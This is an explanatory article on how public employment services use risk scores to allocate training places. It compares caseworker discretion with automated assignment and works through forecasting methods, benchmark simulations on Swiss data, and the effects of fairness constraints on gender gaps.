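# Algorithmic advice to caseworkers and fully automated assignment: estimating the range of effects

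## How public agencies use scores, and who makes the decision

Public services often have fewer places than people who could use them, so someone has to choose. An employment office picks the jobseekers who go on a training course, a child-protection office picks the reports it will investigate, and a court decides which defendants stay in jail until trial. In all three settings, some agencies now give the decision-maker a score, computed from the records of earlier cases, that estimates how likely a case is to turn out badly. Employment offices have used such systems for decades, according to the literature review *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024), and some countries have started to use machine learning for this. An accurate score can still do no good, because its effect depends on what staff do with it.

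### One jobseeker, four arrangements

Nadia, an invented jobseeker, is 46 and kept the accounts of a building-supplies firm for fourteen years until it closed. She registers at her local employment office, which runs a three-month bookkeeping course. The course is a programme, meaning a service with limited places, and its capacity is twelve. About thirty people registered at the office could take it. Giving one person a place keeps someone else out, so the office has to consider more than whether the course would help Nadia.

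In the simplest arrangement a caseworker, who is a public employee, decides alone which service a person gets, after reading her file and talking to her. According to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the Austrian employment service's rules have advisers go through a jobseeker's wishes, her career so far and the causes of her unemployment, and discuss her chances on the labour market. Some of what the caseworker learns in such a conversation is private information, meaning that he knows it but the data do not contain it. Nadia, for example, mentions that a former supplier may need a bookkeeper in the spring.

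Suppose the same caseworker now sees a risk score, which is the predicted probability of a bad outcome. Here the outcome is long-term unemployment, meaning twelve months or more of continuous unemployment, and Nadia's score is 60%. The model predicts that about sixty of every hundred people with records like hers will still be out of work a year from now. Software of this sort is a decision-support tool, because it gives the caseworker a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to him. He may call Nadia in sooner, offer her the course, or do nothing.

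In a third arrangement, the software enters a recommendation in Nadia's file, "bookkeeping course: no", which takes effect unless the caseworker overrides it. He has the same formal powers as before, but using them now takes effort, and perhaps a written reason, while accepting the recommendation takes none. A caseworker with forty files who looks closely at only ten has in practice left the other thirty to the software.

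Under automated assignment, a fixed rule determines whether Nadia gets a place, and no person decides her case. The office might rank all thirty candidates by risk score and fill the twelve places from the top. If Nadia ranks fourteenth, she does not get on the course, and the supplier's job in the spring has no effect on the result. People still decided, earlier and for all candidates at once, which outcome the model predicts, whether high scores count for or against a candidate, and where to set the cutoff.

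Real systems do not always fit one of these descriptions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted that Austria planned to require advisers to use its tool from 1 January 2021, but that they would have kept full authority to decide and could have overridden the result based on additional information. This account comes from *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a case record by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. Whether the plan amounts to the second arrangement or the third depends on how the advisers would have behaved, so the rules alone are not enough to classify it.

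### Predicting who is at risk and predicting who will benefit

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) distinguishes four things that talk of "the algorithm" often conflates. X is the set of features in a person's record, such as education and employment history, and R is the risk score that a model computes from them. D is the decision, which may be a place on a course or just an instruction to send off a minimum number of applications each month. Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 if not. R is a forecast of Y and does not by itself show how D affects Y.

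That takes two further quantities. Let Y(1) be what would happen to Nadia if she took the bookkeeping course and Y(0) what would happen if she did not. These are her potential outcomes, and the office will only ever see one of them. Her treatment effect is the difference,

Y(1) − Y(0).

The course's effect on her equals −1 if it keeps her out of long-term unemployment and 0 if it makes no difference. It equals +1 if the course leads to long-term unemployment, for instance because she misses out on the supplier's job while spending three months in a classroom. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the course, so analysts estimate the average effect for people with similar records, which is the probability of long-term unemployment with the course minus the probability without it.

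Suppose one place is left and the other candidate is Karl, a 59-year-old roofer whose back has given out. Karl's risk of long-term unemployment is 80% without the course and 75% with it, because three months of bookkeeping will not help a roofer much. Nadia's is 60% without the course and 40% with it. Karl is at higher risk, but the place lowers his risk by 5 percentage points and hers by 20. With a hundred such pairs and a hundred places, an office that chose by risk would give every place to people like Karl and end up with 135 long-term unemployed people out of two hundred (75 like Karl and 60 like Nadia). An office that chose by benefit would end up with 120.

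If the course instead cut Karl's risk from 80% to 50%, he would be the right choice on both risk and benefit, but the two risk scores would be the same as before. Risk scores alone therefore can't show who would benefit more. Models of this type can help identify people in danger of long-term unemployment, as van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021) argue in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, but identifying those people is different from knowing what would help them. Knowing what would help matters because labour-market programmes have small positive effects on average, with large differences between programmes and between groups of people, according to Zezulka and Genin's summary of evaluations across OECD countries.

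The example has so far left out that a model learns from people whom the office has already treated in some way. If half of the people like Nadia had taken the course in earlier years, and were otherwise no different from the half who had not, their records would show a long-term unemployment rate of 50%, midway between 40% with the course and 60% without it. Her score would then be 50% rather than 60% because the course works for people like her. Conversely, Zezulka and Genin worry that people whom a model labels high-risk may resemble people who received programmes that did not work. An office that reads such a score as proof that a person is beyond help would be blaming the jobseeker for the failure of an old programme.

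An agency could instead build a model that estimates treatment effects directly and ranks people by them, as Zezulka and Genin favour. But treatment effects are harder to estimate, and the two best-documented tools in Europe both predict the chance of finding work.

### Opposite rules in Flanders and Austria

The Flemish public employment service, VDAB, at first used its risk scores only to help caseworkers and line managers decide whom to contact first, with priority for people at higher risk. The Austrian service, the AMS, planned to use its scores to divide the newly unemployed into three groups: people with good prospects over the next six months, people with bad prospects over the next two years, and everybody else. It planned to concentrate support on this middle group and offer the other two only limited help.

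A person with a very high risk score would have been near the front of the queue in Flanders and near the back in Austria. Zezulka and Genin distinguish policy doves, who train the people at highest risk, from hawks, who withhold training from them because they consider them hopeless cases, and a model can be equally accurate under either policy.

Defenders of the Austrian plan argued that programmes are expensive and would not much improve the chances of people whose prospects are already very good or very bad. The first version of Karl and Nadia's numbers fits this argument. But the argument is about treatment effects, and the AMS model estimated chances of employment. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had made a substantive case for treating such predictions as estimates of how well a programme works, and their own simulation on Swiss records did not support the efficiency argument.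 The plan may have rested on a reasonable hunch, but an agency should want stronger evidence before rationing training by it.

The rule also determines whom the model's mistakes hurt. *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) found that, at the Flemish model's maximum accuracy, jobseekers of foreign origin who later found a job were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk. This error brings people attention they did not need if high risk means an early phone call, but it could keep them out of a course if high risk means limited support. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) singles out an input for care obligations in the Austrian model, which lowered a person's predicted chance of work and by design could apply only to women. Under the Austrian plan, this input might have moved a mother out of the middle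 group and away from support, whereas the Flemish rule would have moved her up the call list.

The two tools have since fared very differently. The Austrian one is dead. The data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, before the national launch, and although a court annulled that decision in September 2025, the AMS had long since deleted the data and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival, as the news site VOL.AT reported in *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. (Eurofound's record describes the ruling as support for the tool's "continued use", but there is no use left to continue.)

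The Flemish agency still scores its jobseekers. VDAB's *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), its monthly bulletin on unemployment, describes an AI model that estimates every day how likely each person is to work at least 28 days within the next six months. Age, work experience, spells of unemployment, desired occupations and language skills are among the inputs. VDAB combines the estimate with caseworkers' own assessments and sorts jobseekers by their distance from the labour market. At the end of August 2026 there were 219,218 of them:

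| Distance | Estimated chance of work within six months | Share of jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | More than 50% | 17% |
| Medium | 35% to 50%, or currently in training or a preparatory scheme | 26% |
| Long | Less than 35%, or health or welfare problems that must come first | 58% |

A 35% chance of work implies a 65% risk of not finding work, but this is not the risk of long-term unemployment, defined as twelve months without work. Temporary and part-time jobs count, so someone who does a month of agency work and then returns to the register is a success in the model. The bulletin also doesn't link any of the three groups to a service, so it cannot show whether VDAB still orders its first contacts by risk. Jobseekers still enter the most intensive form of support through a caseworker's assessment, according to *De toekomst van bemiddeling en begeleiding* (2026), VDAB's brochure on the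 renewal of that service.

### Why analysts estimate a range

A score affects people only by changing decisions. Zezulka and Genin show this in a diagram. Before an agency introduces a tool, an arrow runs from the decision to the outcome, and the score is connected to neither. Afterwards, a new arrow runs from the score to the decision. The records an agency holds just before launch all predate this change. An analyst can use them to check how well the model would have predicted long-term unemployment, but they contain no examples of caseworkers reacting to a score.

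Under automated assignment, the rule fixes every decision, so an analyst can run it on last year's jobseekers and list exactly who would have got which place. Estimating what would then have happened to those people is harder. When caseworkers have the last word, the analyst can't make such a list, because caseworkers respond to the same scores differently. If the scores are 60% for Nadia and 80% for Karl, one caseworker might give Karl the place because he needs it more, another might consider him beyond help and choose Nadia, and a third, who has met them both, might ignore the scores. Before the launch, nobody knows how many caseworkers will respond in each way, and the caseworkers themselves may not know how they will respond.

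The analyst can work out how much difference caseworkers' choices can make. Say the office has one place on the bookkeeping course and one on a job-search course, and the job-search course would leave Nadia with a 55% risk of long-term unemployment and Karl with a 60% risk. In a hundred offices, each with one Nadia and one Karl, sending Nadia to bookkeeping and Karl to job search would leave 100 of the two hundred people long-term unemployed. Swapping the courses would leave 130, and drawing lots would leave 115 on average.

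The figure of 100 is an optimal benchmark, the estimated result if each person, taken in priority order, gets the open programme that helps them most. The figure of 115 is a random benchmark, the estimated result if people, taken in the same order, are placed at random. Analysts can calculate both without knowing how caseworkers behave, so they use them as the ends of a range within which they expect human decisions to fall. But human decisions can fall outside that range. If caseworkers routinely gave the bookkeeping place to whoever had the higher risk score, they would send every Karl there and end up with 130 long-term unemployed people, 15 more than a lottery would produce on average.

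## Forecasting outcomes under assignments that were never made

An employment office that plans to change how it assigns places wants to know in advance how many people would then become long-term unemployed. Its records show each person's outcome only under the decision staff made, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Zezulka and Genin prove that the office can still calculate this number from these records if five assumptions hold.

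### The formula

The calculation sorts people into types, where a type is everybody with the same features X. For each type x and each possible decision d, the analyst multiplies three numbers, and then adds up all the products:

P_post(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x, D = d) × P_pre(X = x | A = a) × P_post(D = d | A = a, X = x)

"Pre" and "post" mean before and after the new policy starts, and the vertical bar means "among people with". A is a characteristic such as gender, included so that the office can forecast outcomes separately for women and men. P_pre(Y = 1 | …) is the old rate of long-term unemployment among people of that type who received that decision, and P_pre(X = x | …) is how common the type is. The office can take both from its records. P_post(D = d | …) is how often people of that type would receive that decision under the new policy, and the office has to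 take it from the policy's plan.

Take a group of 1,000 jobseekers and a course with 250 places.

| Type | People | Long-term unemployment without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 60% | 45% |
| Low-risk | 600 | 30% | 28% |

Until now the office has spread the places evenly, so a quarter of each type took the course. The rate among high-risk people was therefore 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 60% = 56.25%, and the same calculation for low-risk people gives 29.5%. Weighting the two rates by each type's share of the group gives 0.4 × 56.25% + 0.6 × 29.5% = 40.2%, or 402 people.

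Now suppose that only high-risk people can get a place. The 250 places cover 62.5% of them, so their rate falls to 50.625%, while the rate among low-risk people rises back to 30%. The forecast is 0.4 × 50.625% + 0.6 × 30% = 38.25%. The office would have about twenty fewer long-term unemployed people with the same number of places. If it gave all the places to low-risk people instead, the rate would be 41.5%.

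Under automated assignment, this last number follows from the rule. In Zezulka and Genin's simple version of the Austrian plan, the probability of support is 1 if the risk score lies between a lower and an upper limit, and 0 otherwise. With a decision-support tool, the analyst has to guess it. If caseworkers followed the advice "high-risk people first" for half of the places and spread the other half evenly, the forecast would be about 39.2%. She can repeat the calculation with other guesses.

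### What has to stay the same

The true rate after the launch has the same form, but all three numbers in the sum are measured after the launch. The assumptions let the analyst replace two of them with numbers from before the launch. "No feedback" lets her use the old mix of types. Consistency, unconfoundedness and stable effects together let her use the old outcome rates, and "no unprecedented decisions" ensures that those rates exist.

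Consistency means that a person who receives decision d has the outcome Y(d), their potential outcome under d, both before and after the launch. It fails when one label covers two different things. If the bookkeeping course used to be three months with a teacher and the office has since replaced it with a set of videos, the old figure of 45% describes a different course. Zezulka and Genin had a related problem with their Swiss records, where "no programme" covered both people whom the office had assigned to no programme and people who had found work before anyone could assign them. Counting these early leavers would have made doing nothing look better than it is. They compare it to a drug trial in which some patients recover before the trial begins, so the placebo can't have caused their recovery. They therefore estimated when each person without a programme might have started one, and dropped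 the 5,076 people who were back at work by then.

"No unprecedented decisions" means that the new policy makes a decision for a type of person only if someone has made that decision for that type before. If no woman has ever taken the welding course, the office has no outcome rate for women who take it, and the formula needs that number. The formula also can't forecast the effect of a programme that doesn't exist yet. The condition allows the office to send far more roofers like Karl to bookkeeping than it used to, as long as it has already sent at least a few.

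"No feedback" means that the mix of people on the register stays the same. Zezulka and Genin admit that this is not strictly true. Caseworkers' decisions affect people's work histories, and some of those who find a job will lose it and register again as a different type. If this raised the share of high-risk people from 40% to 45%, the rule that reserves all 250 places for them would lead to a rate of 39.75% instead of 38.25%. Zezulka and Genin hope that the effect is small, because the newly unemployed come from the people in work, a much larger group than the one the office deals with. That is plausible for a forecast one year ahead, but less so for a policy that runs for ten years, especially if many of the same people keep coming back.

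A severe recession could violate several assumptions at once, since people from previously safe industries would register and everyone's prospects would get worse. Zezulka and Genin reply that they are forecasting the policy's effect with everything else held equal, not next year's economy. That is reasonable, but it means the office can't check a forecast of 38.25% by waiting a year and comparing it with the actual rate.

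### When trained jobseekers take jobs from others

Stable effects means that the course has the same effect on each type of person under the new policy as it did under the old one. Suppose the town has ten vacancies for bookkeepers, and the course turns twelve people into better applicants. Ten of them may well get the jobs, but the bookkeepers who would otherwise have got them stay on the register. Economists call this displacement. It distorts the usual comparison between people who took a course and people who did not, because it makes the comparison group worse off.

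Measuring displacement therefore requires places with no programme at all. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French scheme that paid private agencies to give intensive job-search counselling to jobseekers under 30 with at least two years of higher education, most of whom had been looking for work for six months or more. The researchers sorted the areas of 235 local employment offices into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose the individuals at random. This let them compare people who missed out in areas where others got offers with similar people in areas where nobody did.

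They focused on jobseekers who had not reported having a job at the start. Eight months later, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job (a permanent contract or a fixed-term one of at least six months) than people in the same areas without an offer. Researchers running a conventional trial would have reported this difference as the effect of the programme. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than jobseekers in areas with no counselling. Compared with those areas, an offer raised the likelihood by only 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After twelve months, the difference between people with and without an offer in the same areas had disappeared.

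Fewer than half of the people offered counselling took it up, so the effect on those who received it was larger than the average effect of an offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 people counselled, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme and 48 people without counselling missed out on one. If they had ignored displacement, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs and no losses. They warn against taking the net loss too seriously because the margin of error includes zero.

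The evidence for displacement is a bit shaky. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow with the share of people who got an offer, although it should have if they were taking other people's jobs. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect this, as eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers. But the loss was much bigger in weak labour markets, at 7.7 points, as one would expect where many people compete for few jobs. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, also found displacement in a newer Swedish experiment with a similar two-level design. They attribute the success of the assistance to caseworkers' referrals to vacancies, which helped people apply earlier for the most relevant jobs and could plausibly hurt other applicants.

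Both experiments tested job-search help, so they cannot show whether training displaces fewer people, as it might if it gives trainees skills that local employers cannot find. Displacement is probably also a smaller problem for an office that only redistributes its 250 places than for one that adds another thousand, because redistribution does not change the number of trained people competing for jobs. Zezulka and Genin cite the French experiment as an example of how the assumption of stable effects could fail, yet they keep it even when they simulate programmes at five times their original size, where it is least believable.

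### Estimating the old outcome rates

With two types of people, an office can simply count outcomes. Real records contain dozens of features, and for most combinations of them there are few people or none, so analysts have to fill in the outcome rates with a model. Zezulka and Genin use a doubly robust score, which combines two models. For person i and decision d it is

Γ(i, d) = μ(d, X_i) + D_i(d) × (Y_i − μ(d, X_i)) / e_d(X_i).

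The term μ(d, X_i) is the outcome model's predicted probability that someone with this person's features becomes long-term unemployed under decision d. The model estimates everyone's probability under the course, including for people who never took it. D_i(d) equals 1 if the person received decision d and 0 if not, so the rest of the formula applies only to people who received it. For them, Y_i − μ(d, X_i) is the prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted probability.

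The last term, e_d(X_i), comes from a propensity model, which estimates how likely someone with these features was to receive decision d. If one in four such people took the course, the formula divides each error by 0.25, multiplying it by four, so each person who took the course also counts for three similar people who did not.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 400 high-risk people took the course and 45 of those 100 became long-term unemployed, so the scores for the course should average 45%. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 55%, it predicts 55 cases among the 100 when there were 45, and the errors add up to −10. Dividing by 0.25, the propensity model's probability of taking the course, gives −40, which is −10 percentage points when averaged over 400 people. Adding this correction to the predicted 55% gives the correct average of 45%.

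Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the propensity model gives 50% instead of 25%. The outcome model's prediction of 45 cases matches the 45 observed, so its errors add up to zero. Dividing zero by 0.5 still gives zero, and the average remains 45%. But if both models are wrong in these ways, the correction is only −5 points and the answer is 50%. The method therefore still works when one of the two models is wrong, but not when both are.

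The score for a single person can be impossible as a probability. Someone who took the course and still became long-term unemployed gets 0.45 + 0.55/0.25 = 2.65, or 265%. Only averages are meaningful, so Zezulka and Genin fit a further model to the scores to estimate the average for people with similar features. The estimated treatment effect is the difference between the averages for two decisions.

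These estimates are less reliable for small programmes. In Zezulka and Genin's Swiss simulation, only 423 of 32,148 people (1.3%) had taken vocational training. For a person whose propensity equals that share, the formula multiplies the prediction error by 76, so a handful of unusual cases can shift the estimate. They acknowledge that they did not account for the uncertainty in these individual estimates.

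### When caseworkers act on private information

Both models can fit the records perfectly and still lead to the wrong answer if caseworkers chose people for reasons that are not in the data. Unconfoundedness rules this out by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, who receives a decision is unrelated to how they would fare under it. This requires the data to include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome.

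Suppose half of the 400 high-risk people have a job lead, like Nadia with her former supplier, and only their caseworkers know about it. Without the course, 40% of those with a lead and 80% of those without one become long-term unemployed, which averages out at the familiar 60%. The course lowers everyone's risk by 15 points. Caseworkers sensibly gave last year's 100 high-risk places to people without a lead. The overall rate was still 40.2%, but the records now look very different:

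| High-risk people | Long-term unemployment in the records | True average for the type |
|---|---|---|
| With the course | 65% | 45% |
| Without the course | 53.3% | 60% |

An analyst who relied only on the records would conclude that the course harms people. She would forecast that an automated rule giving all 250 places to high-risk people would raise the rate from 40.2% to 42.25%. The rate would actually fall to 38.25%, as long as the rule picked among high-risk people without regard to their leads. A doubly robust score would not correct her forecast, because neither of its models includes the leads.

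Zezulka and Genin consider unconfoundedness reasonable when rich administrative data capture most of what matters for the decision. Their Swiss records include information about each caseworker and the caseworker's rating of the jobseeker's employability. The rating helps because it will reflect part of what the caseworker learns in conversation. But it has only three levels, so it can't record details such as a supplier who may be hiring in the spring. They cite *"We Would Never Write That Down"* (Petersen et al., 2021), a study of classifications of the unemployed, as a case where the assumption fails.

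Unconfoundedness holds by design once an automated rule is running, because the rule uses only recorded features, perhaps with a lottery to break ties. A job lead that is not in the data therefore cannot affect who gets a place. But the theorem also requires unconfoundedness before the launch, and automating future decisions does not remove confounding from old records. The analyst's forecast of 42.25% was wrong even though it was for a fully automated rule. If the office had assigned some of last year's places by lottery among people with the same features, she could have used those cases to get the right answer.

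Good records are also not enough to forecast outcomes under a decision-support tool. Suppose the office did hold such a lottery, so the analyst knows the averages of 60% and 45%. This time the course helps only people without a lead, whose risk falls from 80% to 50%, while the risk of people with a lead stays at 40%. The tool recommends high-risk people for all 250 places and the caseworkers agree, but they choose which high-risk people to send. If they first send everyone without a lead, the overall rate will be 36%. If they start with the people who have a lead, perhaps because they seem the most motivated, it will be 40.5%. The formula forecasts 38.25% in both cases, because 62.5% of high-risk people get a place either way.

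## Computing the optimal and random benchmarks

The analyst can fully specify two sets of decisions, one optimal and one random, and use them as benchmarks instead of guessing what caseworkers would decide. Zezulka and Genin computed both benchmarks for Switzerland to bound the long-term unemployment rate that might result if caseworkers saw risk scores.

The analyst first estimates every person's risk of long-term unemployment under each programme and under no programme. She then gives each person a risk score, sorts everyone by priority and fixes the number of places in each programme. Finally, she goes down the list twice, filling the places once by best fit and once at random, and averages people's estimated risks under each assignment.

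The risk score only determines when a person's turn comes. The estimates for the separate programmes determine both where an ideal caseworker would send that person and what the analyst counts as the result.

### Three jobseekers and three options

Suppose an office has one place on a training course and one on a job-search course, and three jobseekers, so one of them has to go without. Their estimated risks of long-term unemployment are:

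| | No programme | Job-search course | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Cem | 30% | 35% | 20% |

If the risk score is the risk without a programme, Ana comes first, then Ben, then Cem. For the optimal benchmark, Ana gets the training place, which lowers her risk the most. Ben gets the job-search course, which is best for him and still open. Cem would also have done best in training, but only "no programme" is left. Their risks are then 40%, 40% and 30%, an average of 36.7%.

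A lottery can fill the three options in six ways, all equally likely:

| Ana | Ben | Cem | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Job search | None | 36.7% |
| None | Job search | Training | 40.0% |
| Training | None | Job search | 41.7% |
| Job search | None | Training | 42.7% |
| Job search | Training | None | 44.3% |
| None | Training | Job search | 46.7% |

The random benchmark is the average of the last column, 42.0%. Three of the six assignments are worse than that, so random assignment is much better than the worst an office could do.

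With thousands of people, the analyst can't list every assignment, so she has a computer draw some at random. Zezulka and Genin ran this lottery ten times for each priority order and averaged the results. The analyst also has to choose between drawing places and drawing programmes. Suppose an office has a hundred jobseekers and ten training places, and the other ninety people get nothing. If she draws a place for each person, everybody has a 10% chance of training, wherever they are on the list. If she draws a programme from those still open, counting "nothing" as a programme, the first person has a 50% chance of training, and the course fills up after about twenty people. Zezulka and Genin drew programmes, so in their lottery people at the top of the list had better odds of getting into a small course. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cem, both methods give 42.0% because each option has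 one place.

"No programme" needs a capacity too. In the example, only one person can go without a programme, so somebody must take the job-search course, even if that person is Cem, whose risk the course raises from 30% to 35%. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026) sets no limit on how many people can go without a programme, which suits an office that would rather leave a place empty than give it to someone the programme would make worse off.

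### Priority order or the lowest total

Going down the list produces the best of all six assignments in the example, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose training would only cut Ana's risk to 57%. She still comes first, and 57% is still the lowest of her three figures, so she gets the place. Ben and Cem get the same as before, and the average risk is 42.3%. Giving Ana's place to Cem and leaving her without a programme would raise her risk by just 3 points and lower his by 10. The average would then be 40.0%, the lowest of any assignment.

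To find this lower figure, the analyst optimises over everyone at once. She looks for the assignment that minimises

Σ r_i(d) × a_i(d),

summed over all people i and options d. Here r_i(d) is person i's estimated risk under option d, and a_i(d) is 1 if the person gets that option and 0 if not. Each person gets exactly one option and no programme goes over its capacity. Körtner and Bach solved a problem of this kind for 62,475 Swiss jobseekers and five options, which means more than 312,000 yes-or-no choices, although they maximised months of employment instead of minimising risk.

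The "optimal" benchmark is optimal only for an office that keeps to its priority order. An office whose rules put people at higher risk first should use it, because the lower figure of 40.0% describes a policy the office has rejected. An office that only wants as few long-term unemployed people as possible should optimise over everyone, but it would then have to explain to Ana why the training place went to a man with half her risk. Both versions also assume that all jobseekers are assigned at the same time. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that a real office may have to place people as they arrive.

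The loss from using a priority order depends on what the order is based on. Goller, Harrer and colleagues (2021), in *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed*, reassigned 10,000 German welfare recipients among three programmes: job training, help with personal obstacles to work, and private placement services. In each version below, about 84% of people got no programme. The outcome is the average number of days in regular employment over the next three years.

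| How the places are filled | Days in employment |
|---|---|
| By lot | 171.3 |
| Longest time since last job first | 172.0 |
| Short decision tree | 174.4 |
| Largest gain first | 177.4 |
| Optimised over everyone | 178.2 |

Optimising over everyone adds 6.9 days to the lottery's result. An order based on expected gain keeps 6.1 of these days, and an order based on time out of work keeps less than one. The order based on time out of work includes only people who had held a regular job at some point, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The average gain of about seven days over three years looks small because it includes everyone who got nothing. Among the people whom the full optimisation moved to a different option, employment rose by 14%.

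The decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a few characteristics, such as last year's earnings, gender and the regional labour market, and a caseworker could follow it on paper. It delivers a bit less than half of the possible gain, strongly favours people in western Germany and never sends men to placement services. In Switzerland, *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) also tested short trees that kept each programme at its observed share of jobseekers. These did slightly better than the caseworkers in all samples but one, where every tree did worse. An office that uses a simple rule should therefore expect to fall well short of the optimal benchmark.

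Körtner and Bach offer a compromise between helping those in most need and maximising the total. Before adding up the outcomes, they transform each one with

u(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1−ε),

or the logarithm of y when ε is 1. The number ε sets how much extra weight an improvement gets when it goes to somebody worse off. At ε = 0 everybody counts equally. At ε = 1, an extra month of work for someone who can expect five months counts twice as much as for someone who can expect ten. Applied to the chances of avoiding long-term unemployment in the second version of the example, the formula still gives Cem the training place at ε = 1. Ana gets it only once ε is slightly above 2, because training does so little for her.

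On the Swiss records the conflict is much milder. With ε = 0, the optimal assignment adds 0.90 months of employment per person compared with giving nobody a programme, and 1.91 months for the quarter of jobseekers with the worst prospects. With ε = 1, the worst-off quarter gains 2.48 months and the average gain drops only to 0.85, because vocational training helps the worst-off quarter most, by 6.4 months on average, and does nothing for the best-off quarter. Körtner and Bach find that the same weighting reduces the average gain more when a programme mainly helps people who already have good prospects.

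### The Swiss simulation

Zezulka and Genin used records of people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003, when Swiss caseworkers assigned programmes at their own discretion. They kept the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assigned people differently, and split the remaining 64,296 people into two halves. One half served to train the models and the other, 32,148 people, to run the simulation. There were seven options:

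| Option | Places | Average effect on the risk of long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 23,785 | – |
| Job search | 5,868 | +3.4 points |
| Language course | 723 | −5.3 points |
| Personality training | 582 | −1.8 points |
| Computer course | 446 | −11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 423 | −11.1 points |
| Employment programme | 321 | +1.8 points |

The three most effective programmes together had room for 5% of the jobseekers. Job search, by far the largest programme, made long-term unemployment more likely on average. But effects varied a lot between people within every programme, so a caseworker could reduce long-term unemployment both by choosing people who would benefit from the computer course and by keeping people out of job search if it would harm them.

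The risk score came from a logistic regression on facts that an office has when a person registers, such as age, past income, qualifications, gender and citizenship. Zezulka and Genin left out the caseworkers' ratings, though they used them to estimate the effects of programmes. If the model predicts long-term unemployment for everyone with a score above 50%, it is right about 64% of the time, which is typical of such models internationally but not very impressive. Predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed would have been right 59% of the time, and the model missed more than six in ten of those who did become long-term unemployed. However, the simulation uses the scores only to rank people, so errors matter only as far as they put people in the wrong order.

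The simulation uses two priority orders. Highest-risk-first follows the Flemish practice. Middle-group-first is based on the Austrian plan and puts people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first, from higher to lower risk, followed by everyone else in random order. It only roughly matches the Austrian system, because that system used two models with fixed cut-offs and because the simulation lets people outside the middle group take any places that are left.

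The observed long-term unemployment rate was 41.4%. The simulated rates were:

| Priority order | Places | Optimal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | As in 2003 | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| Middle group first | As in 2003 | 38.6% | 40.2% |
| Highest risk first | Five times as many | 34.6% | 38.3% |
| Middle group first | Five times as many | 34.6% | 38.3% |

The optimal benchmark with highest-risk-first is 2.8 points below the observed rate, or about 900 fewer long-term unemployed people. The observed rate is also above both random benchmarks, which makes it hard to treat the range as limits on what caseworkers do.

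Middle-group-first never does better than highest-risk-first, which counts against the Austrian argument that training is wasted on people with bad prospects. The 1,592 places in the best courses (vocational training, computer and language courses) probably go to people near the top of the risk list under highest-risk-first, and to people around the 70th percentile under middle-group-first. If training were wasted on the people at the top, the overall rate would have been higher when they went first.

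The lottery's results depend considerably on the order of the list. With seven options and draws among open programmes, all the small courses would be full after roughly the first 3,900 people, or 12% of the list, and job search would be full after the first 14,200. Everybody further down would get no programme. So the random benchmark for highest-risk-first still gives the best courses to people at high risk, and randomises only which of the open programmes each of them gets.

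A fivefold increase in places is a very large expansion. The six programmes would have 41,815 places for 32,148 people, so only the better courses would still be short of places. The forecast also leaves out displacement.

### Why "fair" risk scores widened the gender gap

In the records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. The risk scores reflect this gap, and with the cut-off at 50%, the share of women labelled high-risk is 11.6 points higher than the share of men. Many researchers would call such a model unfair and correct it, so Zezulka and Genin repeated the simulation with two standard corrections. Statistical parity requires the scores to be unrelated to gender. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who do become long-term unemployed, the model labels the same share of women and men as high-risk. They enforced both only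 approximately, but statistical parity cut the difference in labelling to 4.1 points and equal opportunity cut it to 1.9, with no loss of accuracy.

The gender gaps in actual long-term unemployment, in percentage points, came out as follows:

| Priority order and placement | Places | No constraint | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first, optimal | As in 2003 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
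| Highest risk first, random | As in 2003 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Middle group first, optimal | As in 2003 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Middle group first, random | As in 2003 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest risk first, optimal | Five times | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Highest risk first, random | Five times | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Middle group first, optimal | Five times | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Middle group first, random | Five times | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

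In every row the gap is smallest with the uncorrected scores, because the constraints make women look less at risk than they are, and in this simulation a higher risk score helps a person get into a good course. Suppose a woman has a risk of 60%, a man has a risk of 57%, and the computer course has one free place. With accurate scores, she gets the place. A constraint that pulls women's scores down towards men's might give her 56% and him 58%, and then he gets it. Under highest-risk-first with optimal placement and the 2003 places, equal opportunity raised the women's rate from 40.4% to 40.9% and lowered the men's from 37.2% to 36.8%.

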